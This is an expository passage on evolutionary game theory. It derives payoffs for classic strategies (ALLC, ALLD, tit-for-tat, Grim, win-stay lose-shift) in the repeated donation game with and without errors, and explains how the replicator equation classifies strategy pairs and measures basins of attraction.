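# Replicator dynamics and basins of attraction in the repeated donation game

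## What is the repeated donation game, and how are its strategies scored?

The repeated donation game is a mathematical model in which two players meet for many rounds. In each round, both decide at the same time whether to give the other a benefit at a smaller cost to themselves. Biologists and economists use the game to study direct reciprocity, which is cooperation that depends on repeated interactions between the same two individuals.

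A strategy is a player's rule for when to help, and there are infinitely many possible strategies. To compare them, theorists usually imagine a large population whose members follow different strategies, where those that earn more spread at the expense of the rest. The standard equation for this process is the replicator equation. Its outcome often depends on the starting mix of strategies, so theorists ask what share of starting mixes leads to a win for each strategy. These calculations require a score, which is the payoff each strategy earns against every other.

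### A single round

In the donation game a player who cooperates (C) pays a cost c, and the partner receives a benefit b, with b greater than c. A player who defects (D) pays nothing and gives nothing. The payoffs to the player who chooses the row are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c | −c |
| **Defect** | b | 0 |

Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, describes the game in dollars. Each player chooses whether to give up 5 dollars so that the other gets 15. If both donate, each gains 10 dollars, and if neither does, neither gains anything. Against a donor, a player gains 15 dollars by keeping the money and 10 by donating. Against someone who keeps the money, a player gains nothing by keeping it too and loses 5 dollars by donating. Whatever the other player does, keeping the money is better by 5 dollars, the cost of a donation.

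The same holds for any b and c, because a player who switches from cooperation to defection earns c more whatever the partner does. If both players defect for this reason, each earns 0, when each could have earned b − c by cooperating. The donation game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do worse under mutual defection than under mutual cooperation. In a population where a share x of members cooperate, cooperators earn bx − c on average and defectors earn bx, so defectors again earn c more, whatever the value of x.

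The donation game has one more property, which other prisoner's dilemmas may lack. The two diagonals of the table have the same sum, b − c. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, call this "equal gains from switching". Over many rounds, it means that the timing of cooperation has no effect on a player's average payoff. Only two frequencies count:

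average payoff = b × (how often the partner cooperates) − c × (how often the player cooperates).

In *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) call games "additive" if their payoffs split in this way into one part for each player's action. The formula simplifies the calculations below considerably.

### Two kinds of repetition

Repetition alone does not sustain cooperation. Suppose both players know that they will play six rounds. In the sixth round, their choices cannot affect any later round, so both defect. Nothing they do in the fifth round can change that, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, requires both players to know which round is last. Models of reciprocity therefore avoid a known last round, in one of two ways.

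In the first version, a further round follows each round with a fixed continuation probability δ, which is less than 1. Sigmund's example is a die thrown after every round, with a six ending the game. Here δ is 5/6, and the game lasts six rounds on average. In general the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). The players reach a second round with probability δ, a third with probability δ², and so on, which gives a player's expected total as

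A₀ + δA₁ + δ²A₂ + …,

where A₀ is the payoff in the first round, A₁ the payoff in the second, and so on. Multiplying the total by 1 − δ turns it into an average per round. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) explains the purpose of this factor: it makes payoffs comparable across different continuation probabilities. The same sum also describes a game that never ends between players who value each round at δ times the one before, so economists often read δ as a discount factor.

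The second version has infinitely many rounds, and the score is the long-run average payoff per round. Modellers usually add implementation errors to this version. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the common definition, in which, with a small probability ε, a player does the opposite of what the strategy prescribes.

### Five classic strategies

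A strategy specifies what a player does after every possible history of play. If the repeated game is likely to go on for long enough, no strategy is best against every partner. Permanent defection is the best reply to a partner who always cooperates, but a poor reply to one who stops cooperating for good after the first defection.

Much of the literature restricts itself to memory-one strategies, which look back a single round. Four numbers describe such a strategy: the probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, where the first letter is the player's own last action and the second is the partner's. If the game can end, the first move matters as well. The five strategies that recur most often are these:

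| Strategy | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC (always cooperate) | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ALLD (always defect) | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TFT (tit-for-tat) | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WSLS (win-stay, lose-shift) | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

TFT copies the partner's last action. Anatol Rapoport submitted it to the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, which made it famous. Grim cooperates until either player defects, and then defects forever. WSLS (win-stay, lose-shift) repeats its last action if the partner cooperated, which counts as a win, and changes it if the partner defected, which counts as a loss. It therefore cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round (CC or DD) and defects otherwise.

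Sixteen memory-one strategies have only zeros and ones as their four probabilities. They are the corners of a four-dimensional cube, and strategies with intermediate probabilities fill the rest. ALLC, ALLD and TFT belong to a simpler family, the reactive strategies, which can respond only to the partner's last action. Their first and third probabilities are therefore equal, as are their second and fourth. Grim and WSLS depend on both players' last actions.

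### Payoffs without errors: summing the rounds

If nobody makes mistakes, one can write down how two of these strategies play against each other and add up the rounds. Take ALLD against TFT. In the first round TFT cooperates and ALLD does not, so the defector earns b and the TFT player loses c. From the second round on, both defect and earn nothing. Multiplied by 1 − δ, the totals become (1 − δ)b for ALLD and −(1 − δ)c for TFT. Two TFT players cooperate in every round and earn b − c each, and TFT and ALLC do the same with one another. Sigmund arrives in this way at the following table, in which each entry is the payoff per round to the row strategy against the column strategy:

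| | vs ALLC | vs ALLD | vs TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | b − c | −c | b − c |
| **ALLD** | b | 0 | (1 − δ)b |
| **TFT** | b − c | −(1 − δ)c | b − c |

When δ = 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average. If b = 2 and c = 1, ALLD earns 2 per round against ALLC but only 0.2 against TFT, which loses 0.1 per round. Two TFT players each earn 1 per round.

Grim would have the same entries as TFT in such a table, since without errors the two differ only against partners who defect and later return to cooperation. WSLS would have a different entry against ALLD. It switches moves after being exploited and again after mutual defection, so it cooperates, and loses c, in every other round, starting with the first. Its average payoff is therefore −c/(1 + δ), or about −0.53 at δ = 0.9, compared with −0.1 for TFT.

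### Payoffs with errors: a four-state chain

Once errors can happen, there are too many possible histories to list. If both players use memory-one strategies, we don't need to list them, because each round depends only on the previous one, which has just four possible outcomes. The game is then a Markov chain, a process that moves between a fixed set of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

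Let p stand for the first player's four numbers and q for the partner's. Suppose the last round was CD: the first player cooperated and the partner defected. The first player now cooperates with probability p(CD). The partner sees the same round from the other side, as DC, and cooperates with probability q(DC). The two choose independently, so the next state is

- CC with probability p(CD) × q(DC),
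- CD with probability p(CD) × (1 − q(DC)),
- DC with probability (1 − p(CD)) × q(DC),
- DD with probability (1 − p(CD)) × (1 − q(DC)).

The same step for the other three states yields a table of sixteen transition probabilities, the matrix M. If v lists the shares of rounds that the pair spends in the four states in the long run, one further round must leave these shares unchanged, so v = vM. This is a small system of linear equations. Its solution, scaled so that the four shares add up to 1, gives the payoff as

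(b − c) × v(CC) − c × v(CD) + b × v(DC).

Errors change the cooperation probabilities in a strategy. A player who intends to cooperate with probability p does so with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which equals (1 − 2ε)p + ε. TFT therefore becomes (1 − ε, ε, 1 − ε, ε). Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, also give a version for games that can end, v = (1 − δ)v₀(I − δM)⁻¹, where v₀ holds the probabilities of the four outcomes in the first round and I is the identity matrix. This formula weights the rounds as before, so the same method covers both kinds of repetition.

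Without errors, the long-run average payoff can depend on the first move, as Lesigang and colleagues point out. TFT is the standard example. Two TFT players cooperate for ever if both start with C, defect for ever if both start with D, and take turns exploiting each other if one starts with C and the other with D. Their average payoff is b − c, 0 or (b − c)/2 respectively, and TFT's four probabilities don't determine which of these they get. Partly for this reason, Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, keeps all probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1. Any positive error rate lets the pair move from each of the four states to every other, so the long-run share of rounds spent in each state is unique and independent of the first move.

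For two TFT players the transition probabilities are:

| Last round | to CC | to CD | to DC | to DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | ε² |
| **CD** | ε(1 − ε) | ε² | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) |
| **DC** | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² | ε² | ε(1 − ε) |
| **DD** | ε² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² |

Every column adds up to 1, so shares of one quarter each solve the equations. Two TFT players spend a quarter of their time in mutual cooperation, half in alternating exploitation and a quarter in mutual defection. Each cooperates in half of all rounds, however small ε is. A lower error rate makes mistakes rarer, but the players also wait longer for the next mistake that might restore cooperation. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) describe the result as "long and costly vendettas" in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*.

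The other two conditional strategies respond to mistakes differently. After a single slip, two WSLS players both defect once and then cooperate again, while two Grim players defect until both err in the same round. Without errors, pairs of WSLS, TFT or Grim players would all cooperate in every round. At ε = 0.01, the chain gives cooperation rates of about 97% for two WSLS players, 50% for two TFT players and 1.5% for two Grim players.

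For TFT against the two unconditional strategies there is no need to solve the chain. ALLC cooperates with frequency 1 − ε. TFT copies it, again with errors, and so cooperates with frequency (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε + 2ε². ALLD cooperates only by mistake, with frequency ε, and TFT cooperates with it at frequency 2ε(1 − ε): either TFT copies a mistaken donation correctly, or it miscopies a defection. Putting these frequencies into the formula for additive games gives the second payoff table, for infinitely many rounds with errors:

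| | vs ALLC | vs ALLD | vs TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | (b − c)(1 − ε) | bε − c(1 − ε) | b(1 − 2ε + 2ε²) − c(1 − ε) |
| **ALLD** | b(1 − ε) − cε | (b − c)ε | 2bε(1 − ε) − cε |
| **TFT** | b(1 − ε) − c(1 − 2ε + 2ε²) | bε − 2cε(1 − ε) | (b − c)/2 |

For b = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.01 the entries are:

| | vs ALLC | vs ALLD | vs TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | 0.99 | −0.97 | 0.9704 |
| **ALLD** | 1.97 | 0.01 | 0.0296 |
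| **TFT** | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.5 |

In the error-free table, ALLC and TFT earn the same against each other as against themselves, so their payoffs differ only when a defector is present. With errors, their payoffs differ even without defectors. Against a TFT player, ALLC earns 0.9704 and TFT only 0.5, because ALLC does not answer a mistaken defection with another. Against an ALLC player, TFT earns slightly more than ALLC does, because it occasionally skips a donation.

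The two tables still differ when the game is very long and errors are very rare. Two TFT players get b − c each if ε is set to 0 before δ approaches 1, but only half that if the number of rounds goes to infinity before ε approaches 0. Sigmund remarks that the two limits do not commute. In a game with both errors and a finite expected length, TFT's payoff against itself depends on whether mistakes have time to accumulate before the game ends. With ε = 0.01, two TFT players cooperate in about 92% of rounds if the game lasts ten rounds on average, and in about 66% if it lasts a hundred. A result for TFT is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version of the game produced it.

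Payoffs also depend on the kind of error. Sigmund doubts that people who do not want to give would donate by accident, and also analyzes the case in which only intended donations can fail. Two TFT players then end up in permanent mutual defection and earn 0 in the infinite game. The tables above assume errors in both directions, as most of the recent papers do.

### From payoffs to a changing population

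A payoff table describes single pairings. To learn how strategies fare in a population, one needs to know how often each meets the others. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the population shares of n strategies, and let aᵢⱼ be the payoff of strategy i against strategy j, read from the table. If players meet at random, strategy i earns on average

fᵢ = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ,

and the average over the whole population is f̄ = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + … + xₙfₙ. The replicator equation states that the share of strategy i changes at the rate

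dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Under the replicator equation, a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less, at a relative rate equal to the difference. Taylor and Jonker proposed the equation in 1978, and Schuster and Sigmund named it in 1983 (Chen, Yi and Ma, 2026, *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point*).

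The equation follows if payoff is the rate at which individuals reproduce and offspring inherit their parent's strategy. The number of players of type i then grows at rate fᵢ and the whole population at rate f̄, so the share of type i grows at rate fᵢ − f̄. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”* (2025) likens this growth term to one that the geneticist R. A. Fisher proposed earlier for selection with constant fitness. In games, fitness instead changes with the mix of strategies.

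People seldom inherit their strategies, but imitation can lead to the same equation. In Sigmund's derivation, a randomly chosen player occasionally observes another random member of the population. If the other earns more, the player adopts the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Meetings between types i and j happen in proportion to xᵢxⱼ, so the net flow from j to i is xᵢxⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ). Summing over all j gives xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) again.

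Both derivations assume that the population is large enough for chance to play no part, and that it mixes completely, so the probability of meeting a player with a given strategy equals that strategy's share of the population. Neither includes mutation or experimentation with new strategies, so a strategy whose share is zero stays at zero. The table can hold either total payoffs or averages per round, because multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes the speed of the process but not its path.

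The simplex is the set of all possible mixes of strategies, meaning every list of shares that are zero or positive and add up to 1. It is a line segment for two strategies, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. At each corner, the whole population plays one strategy. Along each edge of the triangle, one of the three strategies is missing, and in the interior all three are present. A population's current mix is a point in the simplex, and the replicator equation describes how that point moves over time.

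Under the payoffs in the second table, in a population of 20% ALLC, 30% ALLD and 50% TFT, ALLC earns 0.392 on average, ALLD 0.412 and TFT 0.450. The population average is 0.427, so TFT grows while the other two decline. In a population of 60% ALLC, 30% ALLD and 10% TFT, ALLD has many more unconditional cooperators to exploit and earns 1.188, while TFT earns 0.650 and ALLC 0.400. The population average is now 0.661, so only ALLD grows. The direction of change therefore depends on the starting mix of strategies, even though the payoffs are the same. The set of starting points that lead to a given outcome is called that outcome's basin of attraction.

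## How does the replicator equation separate dominance, bistability and coexistence?

If a population contains only two strategies, A and B, we can describe it by the share x of members who play A, since the remaining 1 − x play B. The simplex is then a line from x = 0, where everyone plays B, to x = 1, where everyone plays A. The population can only move along this line, and the replicator equation allows just a few patterns of movement.

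### Reducing the equation to two differences

A's share changes at the rate dx/dt = x(f_A − f̄), where f_A is A's average payoff and f̄ is the population average. With two strategies, f̄ equals x·f_A + (1 − x)·f_B. Substituting this gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_A − f_B).

The factor x(1 − x) is positive as long as both strategies are present, so it affects how fast the population changes but not in which direction. A's share rises if A earns more than B and falls if A earns less.

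Write π_AB for the payoff of A against B, and name the other three payoffs in the same way. A player meets A with probability x and B with probability 1 − x, so

f_A − f_B = x(π_AA − π_BA) − (1 − x)(π_BB − π_AB).

The four payoffs enter only through two differences, as *Evolutionary games* (2018) also notes. Call them h_A and h_B:

- h_A = π_AA − π_BA is the amount by which A out-earns B when the partner plays A.
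- h_B = π_BB − π_AB is the amount by which B out-earns A when the partner plays B.

The equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[h_A·x − h_B(1 − x)].

Two differences are enough because a bonus for meeting a particular kind of partner benefits both strategies equally. Adding a constant to a whole column of the payoff table therefore leaves the dynamics unchanged, a fact Sigmund uses to simplify payoff tables. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) uses a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. This is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus a bonus of 1 for each player in every round. The bonus cancels, so all results for the donation game also hold for this game.

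### Two signs, five outcomes

When A is very rare, almost every partner plays B, so A's share grows at a relative rate of −h_B. Likewise, B's share grows at a relative rate of −h_A when B is very rare. The signs of h_A and h_B therefore show whether each strategy can spread when rare.

| Who earns more against A? | Who earns more against B? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A (h_A > 0) | A (h_B < 0) | **Dominance of A**: A takes over from every mixed start |
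| B (h_A < 0) | B (h_B > 0) | **Dominance of B**: B takes over from every mixed start |
| A (h_A > 0) | B (h_B > 0) | **Bistability**: each strategy drives out the other once it is common enough |
| B (h_A < 0) | A (h_B < 0) | **Coexistence**: each strategy grows when rare, and both persist |
| Equal (h_A = 0) | Equal (h_B = 0) | **Neutrality**: every mix stays as it is |

These are the only patterns, apart from borderline cases in which just one difference is zero. The expression in square brackets is a straight line in x, going from −h_B at x = 0 to h_A at x = 1, so it crosses zero at most once unless it is zero throughout. Under dominance it does not cross zero between x = 0 and x = 1. Under bistability it crosses from negative to positive, so a population on either side moves away from the crossing point. Under coexistence it crosses from positive to negative, so the population moves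 towards the crossing point from both sides. In the borderline cases the nonzero difference determines which way the population moves, and Sigmund counts these cases as dominance.

Authors count the cases differently. Chen and colleagues list four types for two strategies, since they count dominance by A and by B separately and leave out neutrality. (For three strategies, there are 49 types.) Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, include neutrality but call it non-generic because it requires two exact equalities, which almost any small change in the payoffs would break. They consider it of limited interest for the replicator equation. But in repeated games, exact equalities arise easily because two different rules can lead to identical behavior.

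### The threshold share and the basin

The bracket is zero, and the population stands still, at

x* = h_B / (h_A + h_B).

In a bistable pair, x* is A's threshold share. A population that starts above x* moves to all A, and one that starts below it moves to all B. A population exactly at x* stays there, but the slightest disturbance sends it to all A or all B.

For a bistable pair, the basin of attraction of "everyone plays A" is therefore the stretch of the line above x*. Its size is the fraction of the whole line that this stretch covers:

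basin size of A = 1 − x* = (π_AA − π_BA) / (π_AA − π_BA + π_BB − π_AB) = h_A / (h_A + h_B).

B's basin is the rest of the line. A's basin covers more than half of the line if h_A is greater than h_B, a condition economists call risk dominance.

Under dominance, the winning strategy's basin is every starting population that contains it, so no formula is needed. Under coexistence, every population that starts with both strategies reaches the same mixture, so each pure population's basin contains only itself. Under neutrality, the proportions of the strategies stay at their starting values.

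The signs need to be checked before using the basin formula, because when both differences are negative it still gives a number between 0 and 1, but that number is B's share in the stable mixture. Under dominance, the result lies outside that range or the denominator is zero.

### Dominance: ALLD against ALLC

Let A be ALLD and B be ALLC, without errors. As in a single round, ALLD earns c more than ALLC against either partner, so h_ALLD = c and h_ALLC = −c, and ALLD dominates. The length of the game and the size of b don't matter, because neither strategy responds to its partner's moves. Errors change these differences slightly, to c(1 − 2ε) and −c(1 − 2ε).

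The ratio of one strategy's share to the other's changes at a relative rate equal to the difference in their payoffs. Defectors always earn c more than cooperators here, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks exponentially during the takeover, as e^(−ct). With c = 1, the ratio falls by a factor of e, or about 2.7, in each unit of time, and a population goes from 99% cooperators to 1% in about 9.2 units.

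With b = 2, the average payoff falls from 0.99 to 0.01 over the same period. Under the replicator equation, a strategy spreads when it earns more than the current average, even if the average falls as a result.

### Bistability: TFT against ALLD

Now let A be TFT and B be ALLD, again without errors. From the payoff table for games that continue with probability δ,

h_TFT = (b − c) − (1 − δ)b = δb − c,

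h_ALLD = 0 + (1 − δ)c = (1 − δ)c.

The second difference is always positive, because a TFT player who meets a defector wastes the first donation. The first is positive only if δ is greater than c/b. For smaller δ, ALLD earns more against both partners and dominates, as in the one-round game. Once δ exceeds c/b the pair is bistable, and TFT's threshold share is

x* = c(1 − δ) / (δ(b − c)).

Comparing the two strategies round by round gives the same threshold. In the first round a TFT player donates and a defector does not, so TFT earns c less, whoever the partner is. In later rounds a TFT player earns b − c per round with another TFT player and nothing with a defector, while a defector earns nothing with either. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). TFT earns more overall if its expected gain in these rounds, x(b − c)δ/(1 − δ), exceeds the initial loss of c.

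In Sigmund's dollar example with the die, the initial loss is 5 dollars, and a pair of TFT players gains 10 dollars each in each of five expected later rounds. The threshold is therefore 5/50, or 10%. For b = 2 and c = 1 the results are:

| Continuation probability δ | Expected rounds | Threshold share of TFT | Basin of TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 2 or fewer | none (ALLD dominates) | none |
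| 0.6 | 2.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11% | 89% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1% | 99% |

Longer games lower the threshold but never remove it. A tiny group of TFT players in a large, well-mixed population of defectors still shrinks, because its members almost never meet each other. The replicator equation contains no process that could bring the group above the threshold, so a basin of 89% does not explain how reciprocity could begin among defectors.

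The size of a basin also doesn't measure how fast a population converges. At δ = 0.9, a population that starts with 50% TFT reaches 90% in about 4 units of time. One that starts at 12%, just above the threshold, takes about 33, because the two strategies earn almost the same at first. Both starting points lie in TFT's basin and count equally towards its size.

### Coexistence: TFT against ALLC with errors

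The hawk–dove game is a standard example of coexistence. In the textbook chapter *Replicator Dynamics*'s version, two animals that share food ("doves") get 2 each. An aggressive "hawk" gets 3 against a dove, which gets 1, and two hawks fight and get nothing. Hawks grow when rare because they get 3 against doves, while doves get only 2 against each other. Doves also grow when rare, since they get 1 against hawks and hawks get 0 against each other. The population settles at half hawks and half doves.

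TFT and ALLC have the same structure in an infinitely repeated game with errors, although their mixture is much more uneven. When TFT is rare, nearly every partner plays ALLC. With b = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.01 as before, TFT then earns 0.9998 and ALLC earns 0.99, because TFT saves the cost of a donation when it answers an accidental defection. TFT spreads slowly with this lead of 0.0098.

When TFT is common, its players often meet each other and feud. TFT earns only 0.5 against itself, 0.4704 less than the 0.9704 ALLC earns against TFT, so TFT declines.

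Both differences are negative, with h_TFT = −0.4704 and h_ALLC = −0.0098. In general the stable mixture has the ratio

TFT : ALLC = 2cε / (b(1 − 2ε) − c).

For these numbers the ratio is 0.02/0.96, or about 2% TFT and 98% ALLC. Both strategies then earn 0.9896 on average, slightly less than the 0.99 everyone would earn in an all-ALLC population. The basin formula would give 98% for TFT here, which is ALLC's share of the mixture.

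The mixture exists only if b(1 − 2ε) is greater than c, which at b = 2 and c = 1 means an error rate below 25%. Above that rate, TFT dominates ALLC because mistakes are so frequent that ALLC gains less from not retaliating than its extra donations cost.

The table for a related game in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* offers a check on all three pairs. The players in that game take turns to move, and errors occur. The relevant total payoffs are:

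| | vs ALLD | vs TFT | vs ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLD** | 10.0 | 24.8 | 280.0 |
| **TFT** | 5.1 | 104.5 | 194.5 |
| **ALLC** | −80.0 | 176.6 | 190.0 |

ALLD earns 90 more than ALLC against either of the two, so it dominates. The other two pairs are classified by how much more each strategy earns against itself than the other strategy earns against it. For TFT and ALLD, these differences are 79.7 and 4.9. Both are positive, so the pair is bistable, with a threshold of about 6% TFT. For TFT and ALLC, they are −72.1 and −4.5. Both are negative, so the two strategies coexist, also at about 6% TFT. The classification is the same whether the players move simultaneously or in turn.

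### How a small error rate changes the class

Without errors, all four payoffs between TFT and ALLC are b − c, so both differences are zero and the pair is neutral. Any mixture of the two, such as 90% TFT and 10% ALLC, stays as it is. With any positive error rate below the limit for coexistence, only one mixture is stable.

Sigmund derives a formula that covers errors and a finite expected length together. In the notation used here, one replaces δ in the error-free threshold formula by θ = δ(1 − 2ε), to get

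c(1 − θ) / (θ(b − c)).

As long as bθ is greater than c, this is both TFT's threshold share against ALLD and, if there are errors, TFT's share in the stable mixture with ALLC. The agreement between the two becomes important when all three strategies are present. For b = 2 and c = 1, the mixture of TFT and ALLC depends on the length of the game and the error rate as follows:

| Game | Stable share of TFT | Payoff lead of TFT when rare |
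|---|---|---|
| No errors, any length | every share persists | 0 |
| Ten rounds on average, ε = 0.01 | 13% | 0.0088 |
| Ten rounds on average, ε = 0.0001 | 11% | 0.00009 |
| Infinitely many rounds, ε = 0.01 | 2% | 0.0098 |
| Infinitely many rounds, ε = 0.0001 | 0.02% | 0.0001 |

In the ten-round game, the stable mixture of TFT and ALLC hardly depends on the error rate. Fewer mistakes reduce TFT's gain against ALLC and its losses in feuds by about the same factor, so the two still balance at nearly the same share. But selection becomes extremely weak as mistakes become rarer. At ε = 0.0001, a rare TFT type needs about 7,700 units of time to double its share, compared with the 9.2 units in which ALLD replaces ALLC. TFT and ALLC formally coexist, but over periods shorter than this doubling time, the pair behaves almost neutrally.

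In the infinite game, TFT's gain against ALLC still shrinks as errors become rarer, but two TFT players lose half their payoff to feuds at any positive error rate. TFT therefore declines quickly whenever it is common, and its stable share approaches zero. Setting ε to exactly zero removes the feuds, so an error-free analysis is a good approximation for short games with rare mistakes but a poor one for games long enough for feuds to develop.

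Whether TFT and ALLD are bistable or neutral also depends on which actions can go wrong. If only intended donations can fail, two TFT players in the infinite game earn nothing, as do defectors, and Sigmund finds that the two strategies become neutral.

### Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability

Game theory has older tests of a strategy, which assume that the population already plays it. A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no other strategy earns more against it than it earns against itself. If A and B are the only strategies, A is a Nash equilibrium when h_A is zero or positive. It is a strict Nash equilibrium when h_A is positive, because a player who switched to B would then earn less.

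Evolutionary stability, a concept that John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in the early 1970s, adds a condition for ties. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it earns more than any mutant strategy as long as the mutants make up a small enough share of the population. Suppose that a small share m of an A population switches to B. A's lead over B is then

h_A(1 − m) − h_B·m.

If h_A is positive, A leads when m is small enough. If h_A is zero, only the second term remains, and A leads only if h_B is negative. A is therefore evolutionarily stable if it earns more than B against A, or if the two tie against A and A earns more than B against B.

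These definitions match the classification as follows, leaving aside the borderline cases:

| Case | Nash equilibria | Evolutionarily stable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | the dominant strategy | the dominant strategy | ALLD against ALLC |
| Bistability | both strategies and the threshold mixture | both strategies | TFT against ALLD, δ > c/b |
| Coexistence | the stable mixture | the stable mixture | TFT against ALLC with errors |
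| Neutrality | every mixture | none | TFT against ALLC without errors |

For mixtures, the definitions apply to a player who chooses between the two strategies at random in the given proportions. Chen and colleagues give a general test for whether a rest point with all strategies present is evolutionarily stable, assuming there is only one such point. For two strategies, the test reduces to the sign of h_A + h_B. The rest point is a stable mixture if the sum is negative and a threshold if it is positive.

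The folk theorem of evolutionary game theory is a group of results that connects these concepts to the replicator equation. If a strategy is a strict Nash equilibrium, populations close enough to it return to it. Taylor and Jonker proved the same for evolutionarily stable strategies. If a population that contains every strategy settles to a fixed composition, that composition is a Nash equilibrium. The converse does not always hold, since the threshold mixture of TFT and ALLD is a Nash equilibrium but populations move away from it.

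Whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable also depends on its possible rivals. Against ALLD alone, TFT is stable once δ exceeds c/b. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) points out that TFT is no longer evolutionarily stable when ALLC is also available, because without errors ALLC does just as well in a TFT population. TFT is then only neutrally stable, meaning that it does at least as well as rare mutants. If players may use any strategy, no strategy in the error-free repeated game is evolutionarily stable. For any given strategy, one can construct another that differs only in situations that never arise between the two, so both earn the same payoffs.

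Even where the older concepts apply, they give only a yes-or-no answer. With b = 2 and c = 1, TFT and ALLD are each evolutionarily stable against the other at both δ = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, although TFT's basin grows from 33% to 99%. García and Traulsen note that evolutionary stability "is silent about the path to get there".

Some researchers therefore use the two methods in sequence. In *Iterated crowdsourcing dilemma game*, Oishi, Cebrian and colleagues (2014) studied a repeated game in which firms decide whether to crowdsource a task and whether to sabotage a competitor that does so. They searched 4,096 reactive strategies and found 16 that were evolutionarily stable for some values of the damage and cost of an attack. For some values several were stable at once, so they ran the replicator equation among them and compared basin sizes. In one range of values, the only two stable strategies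 were a relative of WSLS and a strategy that always crowdsources and attacks. The relative of WSLS had the larger basin throughout.

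## Why is a larger basin of attraction taken as an advantage?

Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability cannot rank the two strategies in a bistable pair, because both strategies meet both conditions. Maynard Smith recognized this limit of his own concept, evolutionary stability, and wrote that biologists must consider "change as well as constancy" if a game has several evolutionarily stable strategies. Huttegger and Zollman (2013) start from this remark in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*. *Basins of Attraction* likewise argues that, in economics, an equilibrium is a plausible outcome only if players have some way of reaching it.

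Theorists therefore compare basins. A strategy has a relative advantage over a rival if its basin covers more than 50% of the line between them, so that its threshold share is below one half. Several arguments support this criterion, each with its own assumptions about where populations start and what disturbs them.

### Random starts and large invasions

Suppose we know nothing about the starting mix and treat every share of strategy A between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A wins if its starting share is above the threshold x*, which happens with probability 1 − x*, the size of A's basin. With b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.75, TFT's threshold against ALLD is one third, so TFT wins from a random start with a probability of 67%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* interprets basin size this way, explicitly assuming that all initial conditions are equally likely.

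A different assumption about the starting shares can completely change TFT's probability of winning, even when the payoffs and basins stay the same. Suppose 100 founders each choose TFT or ALLD by a coin toss, and a large population grows from them in the same proportions. TFT's starting share will almost always lie between 35% and 65%, and TFT wins with a probability of more than 99.9%. If TFT instead always starts below 10%, it never wins.

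Basin size also measures the largest invasion a strategy can repel, without any reference to probabilities. Suppose that everyone plays A until a group of B players arrives and makes up a share m of the population. A recovers if its remaining share, 1 − m, is above x*, which means that m must be below 1 − x*, the size of A's basin. At δ = 0.75, a TFT population recovers from any invasion in which defectors make up less than 67% of the total, while an ALLD population recovers only if TFT players make up less than 33%. This difference matters only if invasions sometimes reach 33%. If newcomers never exceed 5%, for example, both populations repel every invasion.

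### A population split in half

The strategy with the larger basin is also the one that earns more when half of the population plays A and half plays B. To prove this, recall that A's lead over B at share x is

f_A − f_B = h_A·x − h_B(1 − x),

where h_A and h_B are the amounts by which each strategy out-earns the other against its own kind. At x = 1/2 the lead is (h_A − h_B)/2, which is positive exactly when h_A is greater than h_B. The same condition puts the threshold, h_B/(h_A + h_B), below one half. In terms of the four payoffs, A has the larger basin if

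π_AA + π_AB > π_BA + π_BB.

One can therefore apply the 50% criterion by comparing the sums of the two rows of a payoff table. For b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, TFT's row adds up to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and ALLD's to 0.2 + 0 = 0.2.

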